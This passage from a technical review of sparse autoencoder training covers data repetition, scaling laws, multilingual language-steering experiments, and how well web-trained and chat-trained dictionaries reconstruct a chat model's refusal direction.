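Later work has been less favourable to such classifiers. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on classifiers for harmful intent in chat prompts. A linear classifier on raw activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompts, and classifiers on dictionary features did worse. The team also tried an extreme form of oversampling by adding the classifier's own prompts to the text used to fine-tune the dictionary and varying how often they were repeated. This made no significant difference, at least compared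 with the noise between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covered many more datasets and found no way to combine dictionary features with standard methods that consistently beat combinations of standard methods alone.

These results are about classifiers, and a dictionary can cover a topic well without improving on a good classifier. The 0.96 suggests that features learned from heavily oversampled text keep working when the same content appears in another language, but it is an average over languages and encodings, with no separate figure for Korean or Hebrew.

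### Unique activations and presentations

Anthropic could generate as much text as it wanted. When a language has little text on the web and models may not write it well, the easiest way to increase its share of the mix is to repeat the existing text. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much repetition works, although it studies repetition as a way to save disk space. Stored activations take up a lot of space, and repeating a smaller set would save most of it.

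Their experiment separates two quantities that earlier studies had usually varied together. One is $U$, the number of unique activations in the training set. The other is the number of presentations, $N$, which is how many activations the optimizer processes, including repeats. If it processes each of 20 million unique activations 32 times, $U$ is 20 million and $N$ is 640 million.

Koriagin and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B on English web text from the FineWeb corpus. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with an average of 32 active features per token, in four widths and with three values of $N$. For each of the twelve combinations of width and $N$, they tried eight values of $U$, which gave anything from one pass over fresh activations to 128 passes over a small set. They scored all 96 runs by EV on a million held-out tokens.

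Repeating a very small set of activations gave a lower EV than training on fresh ones. At 128 million presentations, a dictionary of width 16k had an EV of 0.580 when trained on the same million activations 128 times and 0.639 when every activation was fresh. But EV rose quickly as $U$ grew and then levelled off. The table gives the range in which each curve levelled off. The lower number is the smallest tested $U$ with an EV within 0.005 of the best on that curve, and the upper number is the next size tested.

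| Width | 128 million presentations | 640 million presentations | 1.28 billion presentations | Best EV at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8–16 million | 20–40 million | 20–40 million | 0.653 |
| 32k | 16–32 million | 40–80 million | 40–80 million | 0.681 |
| 64k | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 80–160 million | 0.703 |
| 128k | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 160–320 million | 0.720 |

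At the largest budget, a dictionary needs about 1,200 unique activations per feature, so the requirement doubles when the width doubles. It hardly depends on the number of presentations, provided the dictionary trains for long enough. The narrowest dictionary did about as well with 20 million activations replayed 64 times as with 1.28 billion fresh ones. The smaller set takes up 153 gibibytes, compared with 9.5 tebibytes for the larger one.

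The same pattern appeared in an early and a late layer of Llama, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. The researchers ran each setting in the main grid only once, so they can't say how much of a 0.005 difference is due to chance.

This is encouraging for scarce languages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which studied repetition in language-model training, reports that the web corpus OSCAR held on the order of 100 million usable tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. If the plateau were the same in those languages, that would be enough for a Basque-only dictionary of up to 64k features, but not 128k.

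### Python and mathematics

Koriagin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on Python code alone and on mathematical web pages alone. They kept the model, layer and sparsity the same, used a width of 32k and 640 million presentations, and evaluated each dictionary on held-out text from its own domain.

| Training and test text | EV at 20 million unique | EV at 40 million | EV at 80 million | EV at 640 million (no repeats) |
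|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.7081 | 0.7119 | 0.7143 | 0.7155 |
| Mathematics | 0.6523 | 0.6608 | 0.6649 | 0.6673 |

By the 0.005 criterion, Python needs 40 million unique activations, the same as web text, and mathematics needs 80 million. The difference is small, since mathematics misses the criterion at 40 million by only 0.0015. With a tolerance of 0.0025, both domains need 80 million, and with a tolerance of 0.01, Python needs 20 million and mathematics 40 million. Either domain therefore needs a few tens of millions of different tokens at this width, with mathematics perhaps needing somewhat more.

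EV isn't comparable between languages or between kinds of text, so the higher EV for Python doesn't show that dictionaries represent Python better.

These runs are most relevant to training a separate dictionary for each domain. The code-only suite for Qwen from the previous section used 110 million tokens for 40,960 features. If that model also needs only about 1,200 activations per feature for reconstruction, 50 million tokens would have been enough. The runs don't show how much Python a mixed dictionary needs, because there Python competes with prose for features and may also share some with it. Koriagin and colleagues didn't test either dictionary on text outside its domain.

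### Absorption and reproducibility

Other qualities of a dictionary may not level off at the same point as reconstruction. Koriagin and colleagues tested 24 of their dictionaries on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Scores for automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model can describe a feature and predict when it fires, were high throughout, but in some cases they still rose slightly past the EV plateau. The accuracy of classifiers built on a few features barely changed.

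More unique activations did not reliably reduce feature absorption. At widths of 32k and 64k, absorption increased slightly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three other language models, where dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

Absorption requires a specific feature to take over from the general one, so more varied text may increase it by giving the dictionary more chances to learn specific features. If so, collecting more text in a scarce language won't eliminate absorption and may add to it. The standard test covers only the first letters of English words, so nobody knows how absorption behaves in the added language.

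Ghosh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a dictionary trained on less data learns the same features. They paired each feature of a small-data dictionary with one in the 500-million-token reference. They counted a pair as a strict match only if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

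| Activations used | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Many of the unmatched features had a recognisable counterpart, but the counterpart could respond to different text. In one pair, the small-data feature responded to medical words such as the names of diseases, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

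The 29% should be compared with the match between two full runs, which would also be below 100%, because earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues also describe each activation as used only once, so they didn't test replay. Their result is still a reason for caution about repetition. A group with 5 million tokens of a scarce language might get a respectable EV in that language by repeating them, even though most of the individual features would look different if the group had collected another 5 million. This matters little to someone who only needs good reconstruction, unlike someone who wants to publish a claim about a particular Swahili feature.

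### Features that never occur in the text

Repetition has a harder limit, which Koriagin and colleagues express in a short formula. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens. If the activations were independent draws, the probability that none of $U$ unique activations contains the feature would be

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}.$$

If a feature is active on one token in 100 million ($p = 10^{-8}$) and the training set has $U = 40$ million unique activations, then $pU = 0.4$, and the probability that the set never contains the feature is about 67%. Replaying the set 16 or 64 times doesn't change this probability, because $U$ stays at 40 million. With 40 million activations from fresh text in which the feature is ten times as common, $pU$ rises to 4 and the probability falls to about 2%. Achieving the same reduction with more of the original text would take 400 million unique activations.

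Real text is less favourable than this because its tokens aren't independent. Mentions of an obscure subject are concentrated in the documents about it, so at the same average frequency, a sample is more likely to miss the subject altogether.

A feature must also occur often enough for the dictionary to learn it. By the rule of thumb, the 34-million-feature Claude dictionary, which has about 12 million live features, needs a feature to have a frequency of roughly one in 12 million. A tenfold increase from $10^{-8}$ would raise a feature just above that threshold, but a dictionary of 32,768 features would still be very unlikely to learn it.

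Missing features can't be the main reason small training sets do badly for narrow dictionaries. A feature frequent enough for a place in a dictionary of width 16k should occur about 60 times in a set of one million activations, yet EV reached only 0.580 with that set. A likelier reason is that 60 examples, however often the optimizer sees them, don't determine a feature's direction and threshold well enough for the feature to work on new text. The formula for missing features becomes important for wide dictionaries and for very small samples of a language.

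An older experiment compares repeating text with adding new text, though for English physics texts rather than a language. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) starts from a general dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma-2b and a seed of only 9,200 tokens from physics papers. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on other physics papers but worsened them on physics questions and answers in a different format. The researchers suspect that the dictionary was fitting the layout of the seed text.

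They then used the seed as a search query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a large web corpus. To test the effect on rare terms, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output and counted how many of the terms in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The dictionary trained on the retrieved text covered many more of the rare terms than one trained further on the whole corpus. For a scarce language, the equivalent would be to search a large web crawl for overlooked pages before repeating the known ones.

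### How much a repeated activation is worth

Between one pass and hundreds, repeated activations gradually lose value. Koriagin and colleagues describe this with an effective count, the number of fresh activations that would be worth as much as the repeated ones:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

$R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass. To derive the formula, assume that the value of another pass shrinks as $e^{-r/R^*}$ after $r$ repetitions, then add up the passes. When $R$ is much smaller than the constant $R^*$, repeated activations are worth nearly as much as fresh ones and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is close to $N$. When $R$ is much larger, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ approaches $U(1+R^*)$, so further passes add almost nothing.

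The formula comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who fitted it to language models trained on repeated text and found an $R^*$ of about 15. In their experiments, four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained this way ended with a loss only 0.5% higher.

For dictionaries, Koriagin and colleagues fitted the following law to their 96 runs, with $F$ as the width:

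$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,F^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,F^{-0.526}$$

They don't state the units, but the constants reproduce their measurements if $F$ is in thousands of features and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in millions of activations. The first subtracted term accounts for limited width and the second for limited data. $R^*$ is about 24 at a width of 16k, 17 at 32k, 12 at 64k and 8 at 128k, so wider dictionaries tolerate less repetition.

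At a width of 32k, replaying 40 million activations 16 times is equivalent to training on about 436 million fresh ones. The law predicts an EV of 0.675 for the replayed activations, compared with 0.679 for 640 million fresh ones. This difference is within the tolerance of 0.005.

The law's typical error on the 96 runs was 0.0048, about as large as that tolerance, so it can be used to choose a sensible size for a training set but not to choose between options with similar results. The range it gave matched the measured range in six of the twelve combinations and was one step larger in the other six.

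Suppose a group has 10 million tokens of a scarce language and trains a dictionary of width 32k on 640 million presentations, with the rest of the mix in other languages. The next table applies the effective count to the scarce language alone. Its last column uses the missing-feature formula for a feature active on one in 10 million of that language's tokens.

| Share of the mix | Presentations | Passes | Effective count | Chance that the feature is missing |
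|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 37% |
| 5% | 32 million | 3.2 | 31 million | 37% |
| 20% | 128 million | 12.8 | 95 million | 37% |
| 50% | 320 million | 32 | 151 million | 37% |
| 100% | 640 million | 64 | 173 million | 37% |

Repetition has almost no downside up to a share of about 5%. Raising the share from 5% to 20% quadruples the presentations and triples the effective count, which may well be worthwhile. Going from 50% to 100% removes the other languages entirely and adds only 15% to the effective count. At a width of 128k, the figure in the 20% row would be 72 million instead of 95 million.

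### Repeating one language inside a mix

Only the last row of that table resembles a setup that Koriagin and colleagues tested. They replayed the whole training set, so every activation was repeated equally often. In the other rows, one language repeats while the rest of the mix may be fresh, and the law wasn't fitted to that case.

Evidence from language models suggests that scarce text can be repeated many more times inside a mix than on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 training runs that repeated a limited text source within a supply of fresh text. Most of their examples mix German into English, and they found consistent results for French and Swahili. For German, the best number of passes rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. They contrast this with the common advice, based on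 Muennighoff and colleagues, to repeat a single corpus no more than about four times.

That contrast somewhat overstates the gap. Repeated text is almost as good as fresh text for up to four passes, whereas 15 to 20 passes gave the lowest loss on German. Muennighoff and colleagues also found useful gains up to about 16 passes.

A comparison of formulas is more telling. Sedova and colleagues tested a law with a single effective count for all tokens, which is the approach that Koriagin and colleagues use for dictionaries. On German it failed completely, with a weighted $R^2$ of −40.7, where 1 is a perfect prediction and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. Their own law reached 0.95. It discounts only the repeated language and adds the fresh text separately:

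$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = (1-h)\,D_{\mathrm{total}} + \tau\,D_T$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{total}}$ is the number of training tokens, $h$ is the scarce language's share of them, and $D_T$ is the scarce language's effective count, calculated with the formula in the table above. The fitted constant $\tau$ sets how much a token of that language is worth compared with a token of the fresh text. So there is some support for applying the effective count to one language, but the constants for dictionaries would have to be refitted on mixed data.

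It is hard to guess whether the numbers for dictionaries would be higher or lower. Fresh text in other languages should help the dictionary learn the features that languages share, so those features might tolerate more repetition than the table assumes. Fresh text doesn't help with features that occur only in the scarce language, because they never fire on it. Repetition could also do outright harm, which the effective count can't show because it never falls as $N$ grows. In the German experiments, the loss eventually rose again when the share was too high for the amount of text.

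Two further results from Sedova and colleagues could guide a first attempt, although both come from training language models on English text. First, repeating the best 1% of a web corpus gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion training tokens, while repeating a larger source of somewhat lower quality fewer times gave 2.33. This suggests including noisier pages in a scarce language before repeating clean ones many times. Second, they mixed two limited sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, into general web text. Weighting each source in proportion to its size worked better when both were very scarce, and equal weights worked better when there was more of both. Equal weights therefore look riskiest for the smallest languages, which they are meant to help, because their text is repeated the most.

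### Favouring rare activations without repeating them

There are also ways to give rare material more weight without deciding in advance which language or topic to repeat. Muhamed and colleagues changed the loss. In place of the average over the $n$ activations in a batch, they minimised

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,t\,L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on one activation. For $t$ near 0 this is the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, the activations that the dictionary reconstructs worst dominate the sum, until only the largest loss counts. In a toy dictionary of 64 features trained on children's stories, a very large $t$ reduced the error on rare words and raised the average error slightly. In the physics experiment, it increased the share of features devoted to rare terms. If a dictionary reconstructs Swahili badly, this loss would shift its effort towards Swahili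 automatically. It would do the same for garbled web pages, and nobody has reported trying it on a multilingual mix.

Ghosh and colleagues instead changed how activations were selected. They compared random samples with samples built by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. The second method picked unusually large activations, with an average length 29% above normal in a sample of 5 million. The resulting features were easier to describe in 79% of the comparisons. Reconstruction was worse, most clearly for the smallest samples, because most activations in the text a dictionary has to work on are still common ones.

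## English only against twenty-one languages in equal shares

In *Multilingual Steering by Design* (May 2026), Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues compared English alone with equal shares of 21 languages, the extreme form of upsampling. For several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they trained pairs of dictionaries, one on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in all 21 languages, including English, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish, Maltese and Tibetan. Both had the same JumpReLU design, width, settings and number of training steps, so any difference between them should come from the text or from chance.

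Each of the two corpora holds 2.1 billion tokens, but each dictionary was trained on only about 123 million (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens). For the multilingual corpus, that would be about 6 million of the 100 million tokens available per language, if the training stream mixed the languages well. The paper doesn't describe the order of the text.

The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to layer 15 of the same Llama model shows roughly how much the short runs reduce EV. At a width of 32k, it predicts an EV of about 0.65 for 123 million fresh activations and 0.69 for 2.1 billion. The dictionaries are therefore somewhat undertrained, but equally so within each pair.

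### Building a language vector

The team judged the dictionaries by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes in order to change the output. Here the aim was to change the output language. To build a vector for Hindi, say, they ran Hindi sentences and sentences in the other languages through the model and recorded how active each feature was. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of feature activations on a token, the language vector is the difference between two averages:

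$$\mathbf{w} = \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{Hindi}} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{others}}$$

During generation, they encoded each activation $\mathbf{h}$, added $\alpha\mathbf{w}$ to the feature activations, decoded the result and added back the dictionary's reconstruction error for $\mathbf{h}$. The strength $\alpha$ was 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, for every layer and language.

These steps reduce to something simpler, because the decoder is linear. If $\mathbf{D}$ is the matrix of feature directions, the steered activation is

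$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{D}\mathbf{w}.$$

The reconstruction error on the text being generated cancels out, so the dictionary affects the result only through $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{w}$, the average reconstruction of Hindi activations minus the average reconstruction of activations from the other languages.

That makes steering a narrow test of a language mix, because rare features barely affect an average. A feature that fires with a strength of 10 on 90% of Hindi tokens, and on no others, has an entry of 9 in $\mathbf{w}$. A feature for an ordinary Hindi word that fires equally strongly on one token in 2,000 has an entry of 0.005. A dictionary could steer well into Hindi with one good feature for the language as a whole and hardly any features for Hindi words, even though word features are most of what upsampling should add.

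The paper's formulas also don't scale $\mathbf{w}$ to a fixed length, so at the same $\alpha$ one dictionary may push the model harder than another. A difference in the results could then reflect the size of the push as well as its direction.

### Multilinguality and separability

Al Ghussin and colleagues also used language vectors to decide which layers to steer. At each layer, they calculated the correlation between every pair of the 21 vectors and took the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the resulting matrix. An eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern lies along one direction. The multilinguality score $f$ is the share of the largest one, and separability $s$ is the rest:

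$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

They interpret $f$ as structure that the languages share and $s$ as what keeps them distinct. They hypothesize that steering needs both, so they choose layers where the two scores are close to 0.5. The scores can be computed from the model's own activations, without a trained dictionary. This rule gives layers 14 and 23 for Gemma and a region around layers 13 to 15 for Llama.

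The interpretation of $f$ is doubtful. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the others. With equal numbers of tokens, the 21 vectors add up to zero (with unequal numbers, a weighted sum of them does), so they can't all point the same way. The lowest possible $f$ is 5%, when the vectors are spread out as evenly as possible, and it approaches 100% when they all lie along one line, some pointing one way and some the other. A single outlier can produce a high $f$. If Tibetan activations are far from all the rest, the other 20 vectors each have a component that points away from Tibetan, which is enough to make them look alike. A high $f$ may therefore mean only that one contrast dominates. Low separability is still a bad sign for steering, since vectors along a single line can't distinguish 21 languages.

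### Translation and summarization results

In the translation test, the model got an English sentence and an instruction to translate it, written in one of the 20 other languages. The vector pushed towards a different language, so the prompt might ask for Chinese while the vector pushed towards Russian. The scores are averages over all such pairs. They include the percentage of outputs that a classifier assigned to the intended language, SpBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and COMET, a neural network's estimate of translation quality. In each cell below, the first number is for the dictionary trained on 21 languages and the second is for the English-only one.

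| Model and layer | Intended language (%) | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 14 | 54.4 / 52.2 | 24.8 / 24.9 | 73.6 / 73.2 |
| Gemma, 23 | 24.3 / 21.7 | 19.7 / 18.9 | 58.2 / 55.3 |
| Llama, 13 | 58.2 / 62.1 | 16.1 / 12.2 | 66.3 / 60.4 |
| Llama, 15 | 57.0 / 60.9 | 22.5 / 21.0 | 73.3 / 71.6 |
| Llama, 19 | 24.1 / 21.3 | 23.4 / 22.4 | 68.7 / 62.8 |

The summarization test used 108 English articles with reference summaries in Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference summary, and LaSE measures similarity of meaning across languages.

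| Model and layer | Intended language (%) | ROUGE-L | LaSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 14 | 48.3 / 42.9 | 4.17 / 4.02 | 16.6 / 15.8 |
| Gemma, 23 | 11.8 / 10.8 | 1.25 / 1.15 | 12.4 / 11.3 |
| Llama, 13 | 66.3 / 59.3 | 3.90 / 3.65 | 24.9 / 27.5 |
| Llama, 15 | 30.5 / 44.5 | 2.12 / 4.64 | 30.5 / 27.2 |
| Llama, 19 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 1.84 / 2.45 | 17.6 / 9.9 |

On Gemma, the multilingual dictionary was slightly but fairly consistently better. Across all five layers, three scores and two tasks, it was ahead in 21 of 30 comparisons, tied in seven and behind in two. At layer 14, where both dictionaries steered best, it was 2 percentage points ahead on the language of translations and 5 points ahead on the language of summaries. The two were nearly equal on translation quality.

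On Llama, the multilingual dictionary was ahead in 15 comparisons and behind in 13. Its translations were better at four of the five layers, by 1.7 COMET points at layer 15 and about 6 at layers 13 and 19. But the English-only dictionary more often produced translations in the intended language, also at four of the five layers, and at layer 15 it produced summaries in the intended language much more often. The Llama results don't fit the paper's conclusion that multilingual dictionaries consistently beat English-only ones on both language and quality in both models.

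Some of these differences could be chance, because the paper doesn't report repeat runs with other random seeds and the summarization set is small. The quality scores are also hard to interpret on their own. At layer 25 of Llama, the English-only dictionary had an SpBLEU of 12.1 even though fewer than 1% of its translations were in the intended language. We would expect a much lower score if outputs in the wrong language counted fully. Perhaps SpBLEU covers only the outputs in the right language, in which case the two dictionaries' scores describe different sets of sentences.

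A dictionary trained on English text can steer a model into Hindi or Korean, and there are two possible explanations. First, by the rule of thumb from the first section, a dictionary with 32,768 features can learn a feature that fires on about 0.003% of its training tokens. Features that mark a whole language or script may well fire that often, because English Wikipedia contains foreign names, titles and quotations, often in their original script. Second, features that languages share can help to reconstruct the average difference between those languages. We can infer little from either explanation about rarer Hindi or Korean words.

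### Comparison with Llama Scope and Gemma Scope

Al Ghussin and colleagues ran the same tests with two open suites. With the Gemma Scope dictionary on Gemma at layer 14, 45.0% of translations were in the intended language, with an SpBLEU of 15.7 and a COMET score of 61.8. The multilingual dictionary scored nearly 12 COMET points higher, but the English-only dictionary also scored more than 11 points higher, so almost all of the multilingual dictionary's lead over Gemma Scope must come from something other than the 20 added languages.

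Gemma Scope also did better on some measures. At layer 14, 57.7% of its summaries were in the intended language, compared with 48.3% for the multilingual dictionary. At layer 32, it did better on all three translation scores. At layer 6, 74% of its translations were in the intended language, though their quality was poor. Steering with either new dictionary at that layer failed almost completely.

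The suites differ from the new dictionaries in several ways besides language. The new dictionaries were trained on encyclopedia articles, and the suites on broader mixes of text. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used about 33 times as many tokens for their 16k dictionaries and penalised the number of active features directly. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries and then converted them to JumpReLU. The new dictionaries were trained on passages of 512 tokens, half the length used for Llama Scope. The width of the new Gemma dictionaries is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 16k, to match Gemma Scope, but also lists an expansion factor of 8, which would make it about 28,700. The paper reports neither L0 nor EV for the new dictionaries, so we can't tell whether they were as sparse as the suites or reconstructed activations as well.

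With Llama Scope, only 0.1% of translations at layer 15 were in the intended language, SpBLEU was 0.00 and COMET was 2.7. The other layers were about as bad. Llama Scope's separability was also lower than that of the model's own activations at every layer. The team suggests that mostly English training data and the design of the dictionaries together suppressed the differences between languages. But a lack of multilingual text can't be the main reason for the failure, because the team's own English-only dictionary was trained on text with even less of other languages in it and scored 60.9%, 21.0 and 71.6 at the same layer.

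Other groups have used features from the same suite to control Llama's output language. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, added the direction of a single Llama Scope feature to the model's activations during translation. The output was in the intended language 97% of the time for German, 98% for Spanish, 99% for French, 85% for Japanese and 74% for Chinese. Their task was easier because the prompt didn't favour a competing language. They also report results for the best feature for each language. Translation quality was well below that of ordinary prompting, with a BLEU score of 18 against 38 for German.

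Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026), in *LangFIR*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They kept the Llama Scope features that were active on all of 100 sentences in a language, then removed those that were also active on every sequence of random tokens. Usually fewer than five features remained. In the five languages they examined most closely, the top feature fired strongly only on its own language. Removing the top two features from the model's activations made it worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected its predictions in the others. English was an exception to both results.

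A more likely explanation for the failure is how the vectors were built or scaled. Al Ghussin and colleagues used one strength for three very different sets of dictionaries, whereas Zwirner and colleagues set the strength separately for each feature, and Wong and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 before choosing a strength. If the Llama Scope vectors were much longer than the others, or if a few very active features dominated them, steering with them could have ruined the output. COMET scores near zero would be consistent with that, but the paper doesn't report the vectors' lengths, so this is a guess.

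A fixed strength also makes it harder to compare layers. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026), a steering benchmark from an overlapping team, found that early layers of Llama's chat version need only a low strength and later layers need a higher one. Strong steering at early layers severely damaged the text. A layer that looks poor at one strength might have done well at another, including the layers that the separability rule rejected.

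### Tibetan, Maltese and English

Equal shares should help Tibetan and Maltese more than any other language in the study. The summarization test includes neither. The translation test includes both, but the paper shows results for single languages only as heatmaps of the change relative to the open suites, so no table compares the two mixes on either one.

The benchmark offers some indirect evidence. It scores steering from 0 to 100 by combining how often answers are in the right language with how relevant the answers are. Its "dense" method adds the average difference between languages directly to the activations, without a dictionary. Its SAE method uses dictionaries that another group trained for the chat version of Llama. These are some of the results, alongside those for an English instruction to answer in the target language.

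| Language | Instruction in the prompt | Dense steering | SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 | 6.2 |
| Vietnamese | 79.9 | 96.9 | 11.3 |
| Hindi | 52.5 | 90.5 | 53.8 |
| English | 7.1 | 95.9 | 51.2 |

Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that reconstruction error, or training data with little text in some languages, limited the SAE method. A lack of training text may explain the result for Swahili, where dense steering worked much better. It is a less obvious explanation for Vietnamese, which has plenty of text on the web.

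Even dense steering mostly failed for Tibetan and Maltese, although the model could answer in Maltese when told to. An SAE vector approximates the dense one, so a better dictionary would probably not have made steering work for these two languages. Steering is therefore a poor test of whether a dictionary covers them. A better test would be to compare the two dictionaries' reconstructions of the same Tibetan text at matched L0, and then look for features that respond to particular Tibetan words.

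English could lose the most from equal shares, because its part of the training text fell from 123 million tokens to 6 million. At a width of 32,768, the rule of thumb implies that a feature found only in English must fire at least once in about 32,800 English tokens for the English-only dictionary to learn it, and at least once in 1,560 for the multilingual one. The multilingual dictionary would therefore lack many features for specific English words and topics, except those that also fire in other languages.

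Al Ghussin and colleagues don't measure this loss. They use English as the source language in every test and never steer towards it. Adding English as a target wouldn't be enough to measure the loss, since the steering vector would still provide little information about rare English features. The dictionaries are public, so others could compare EV and L0 on English text, or count how many specific English features remain in the multilingual dictionary.

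### Mixes between the two extremes

The experiment covers only two mixes, one all English and one just under 5% English. It doesn't include proportional sampling or sampling with an exponent such as 0.3, so it doesn't show whether equal shares are better than a milder form of upsampling. It also has no dictionary trained on a single language other than English. A Hindi-only dictionary, for example, would show whether Hindi gains from sharing features with the other 20 languages or loses from competing with them.

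A mix in between could be a much better compromise. Suppose English makes up half of the text and each of the other 20 languages makes up 2.5%. At the same dictionary width, a feature found only in Hindi would have to occur at least once in about 820 Hindi tokens to enter the dictionary, compared with once in 1,560 under equal shares. For a feature found only in English, the minimum would fall from once in 1,560 English tokens to once in about 16,400. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, English would regain roughly half of the features it lost under equal shares, while each of the other languages would lose about half of its own.

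## Web text against chat: two whole dictionaries for one model

An older experiment shows the benefit of training a separate dictionary for one kind of text, though it compares web text with chat, both mostly in English, rather than two languages. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries on a middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. One used text from the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each was a ReLU dictionary with 32,768 features, trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The team also wrapped each Pile passage in the model's chat format, as if a user had sent it.

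They then tested each dictionary on both kinds of text. A lower delta loss is better.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | EV | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Each dictionary had an EV about 6 or 7 points higher on its own kind of text than the other dictionary did. The dictionary from the other domain reconstructed the text less well even though it used more features, so the difference in L0 makes the result stronger. For a rough comparison, Koriagin and colleagues gained about 7 points by widening their Llama dictionaries eightfold, from 16k to 128k.

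The delta losses are less symmetrical. On the Pile, the chat dictionary raised the loss more than twice as much as the Pile dictionary did, but on chat, the Pile dictionary's delta loss was only 29% higher than the chat dictionary's. The Pile dictionary is therefore the better choice for someone who studies both kinds of text equally and can use only one dictionary. Its average delta loss is 0.39, against 0.50 for the chat dictionary. Using each dictionary on its own kind of text lowers the average to about 0.34.

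That improvement takes twice as many features, and the experiment doesn't include a single dictionary of 65,536 features trained on a mix of web text and chat. Such a dictionary might do as well or better, because separate dictionaries each have to learn whatever the two kinds of text have in common. Kissane and colleagues also trained only one dictionary per dataset and tested on only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, although a gap of 6 points is probably too large to be chance.

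### Rebuilding the refusal direction

EV mostly reflects common features, so Kissane and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries could represent one specific concept. Chat models decline harmful requests, and earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls this behaviour. To find the direction, one subtracts the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, both taken at the last token before the answer:

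$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The dictionary's version of the true direction is $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{w}$, as for the language vectors in the previous section, except that $\mathbf{w}$ compares average feature activations on harmful and harmless instructions. With 64 pairs of instructions, the chat dictionary's $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ was much closer to the true direction than the Pile dictionary's.

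They also measured how many features it takes to express the direction. They picked the $k$ features with the largest entries in $\mathbf{w}$, positive or negative, and fitted new coefficients $c_i$ to minimise

$$\Bigl\lVert \mathbf{r} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to beat a single feature from the chat dictionary.

The chat dictionary's features were also easier to interpret. Its top feature fired on the formatting markers at the end of harmful requests. Its second did the same, often for requests with sexual content, and its third fired at the end of harmless requests. One of the Pile dictionary's top three features also fired at the end of harmless requests, but the other two fired mostly at the end of the assistant's answers and on line breaks in text about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to the refusal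 direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words such as "bomb".

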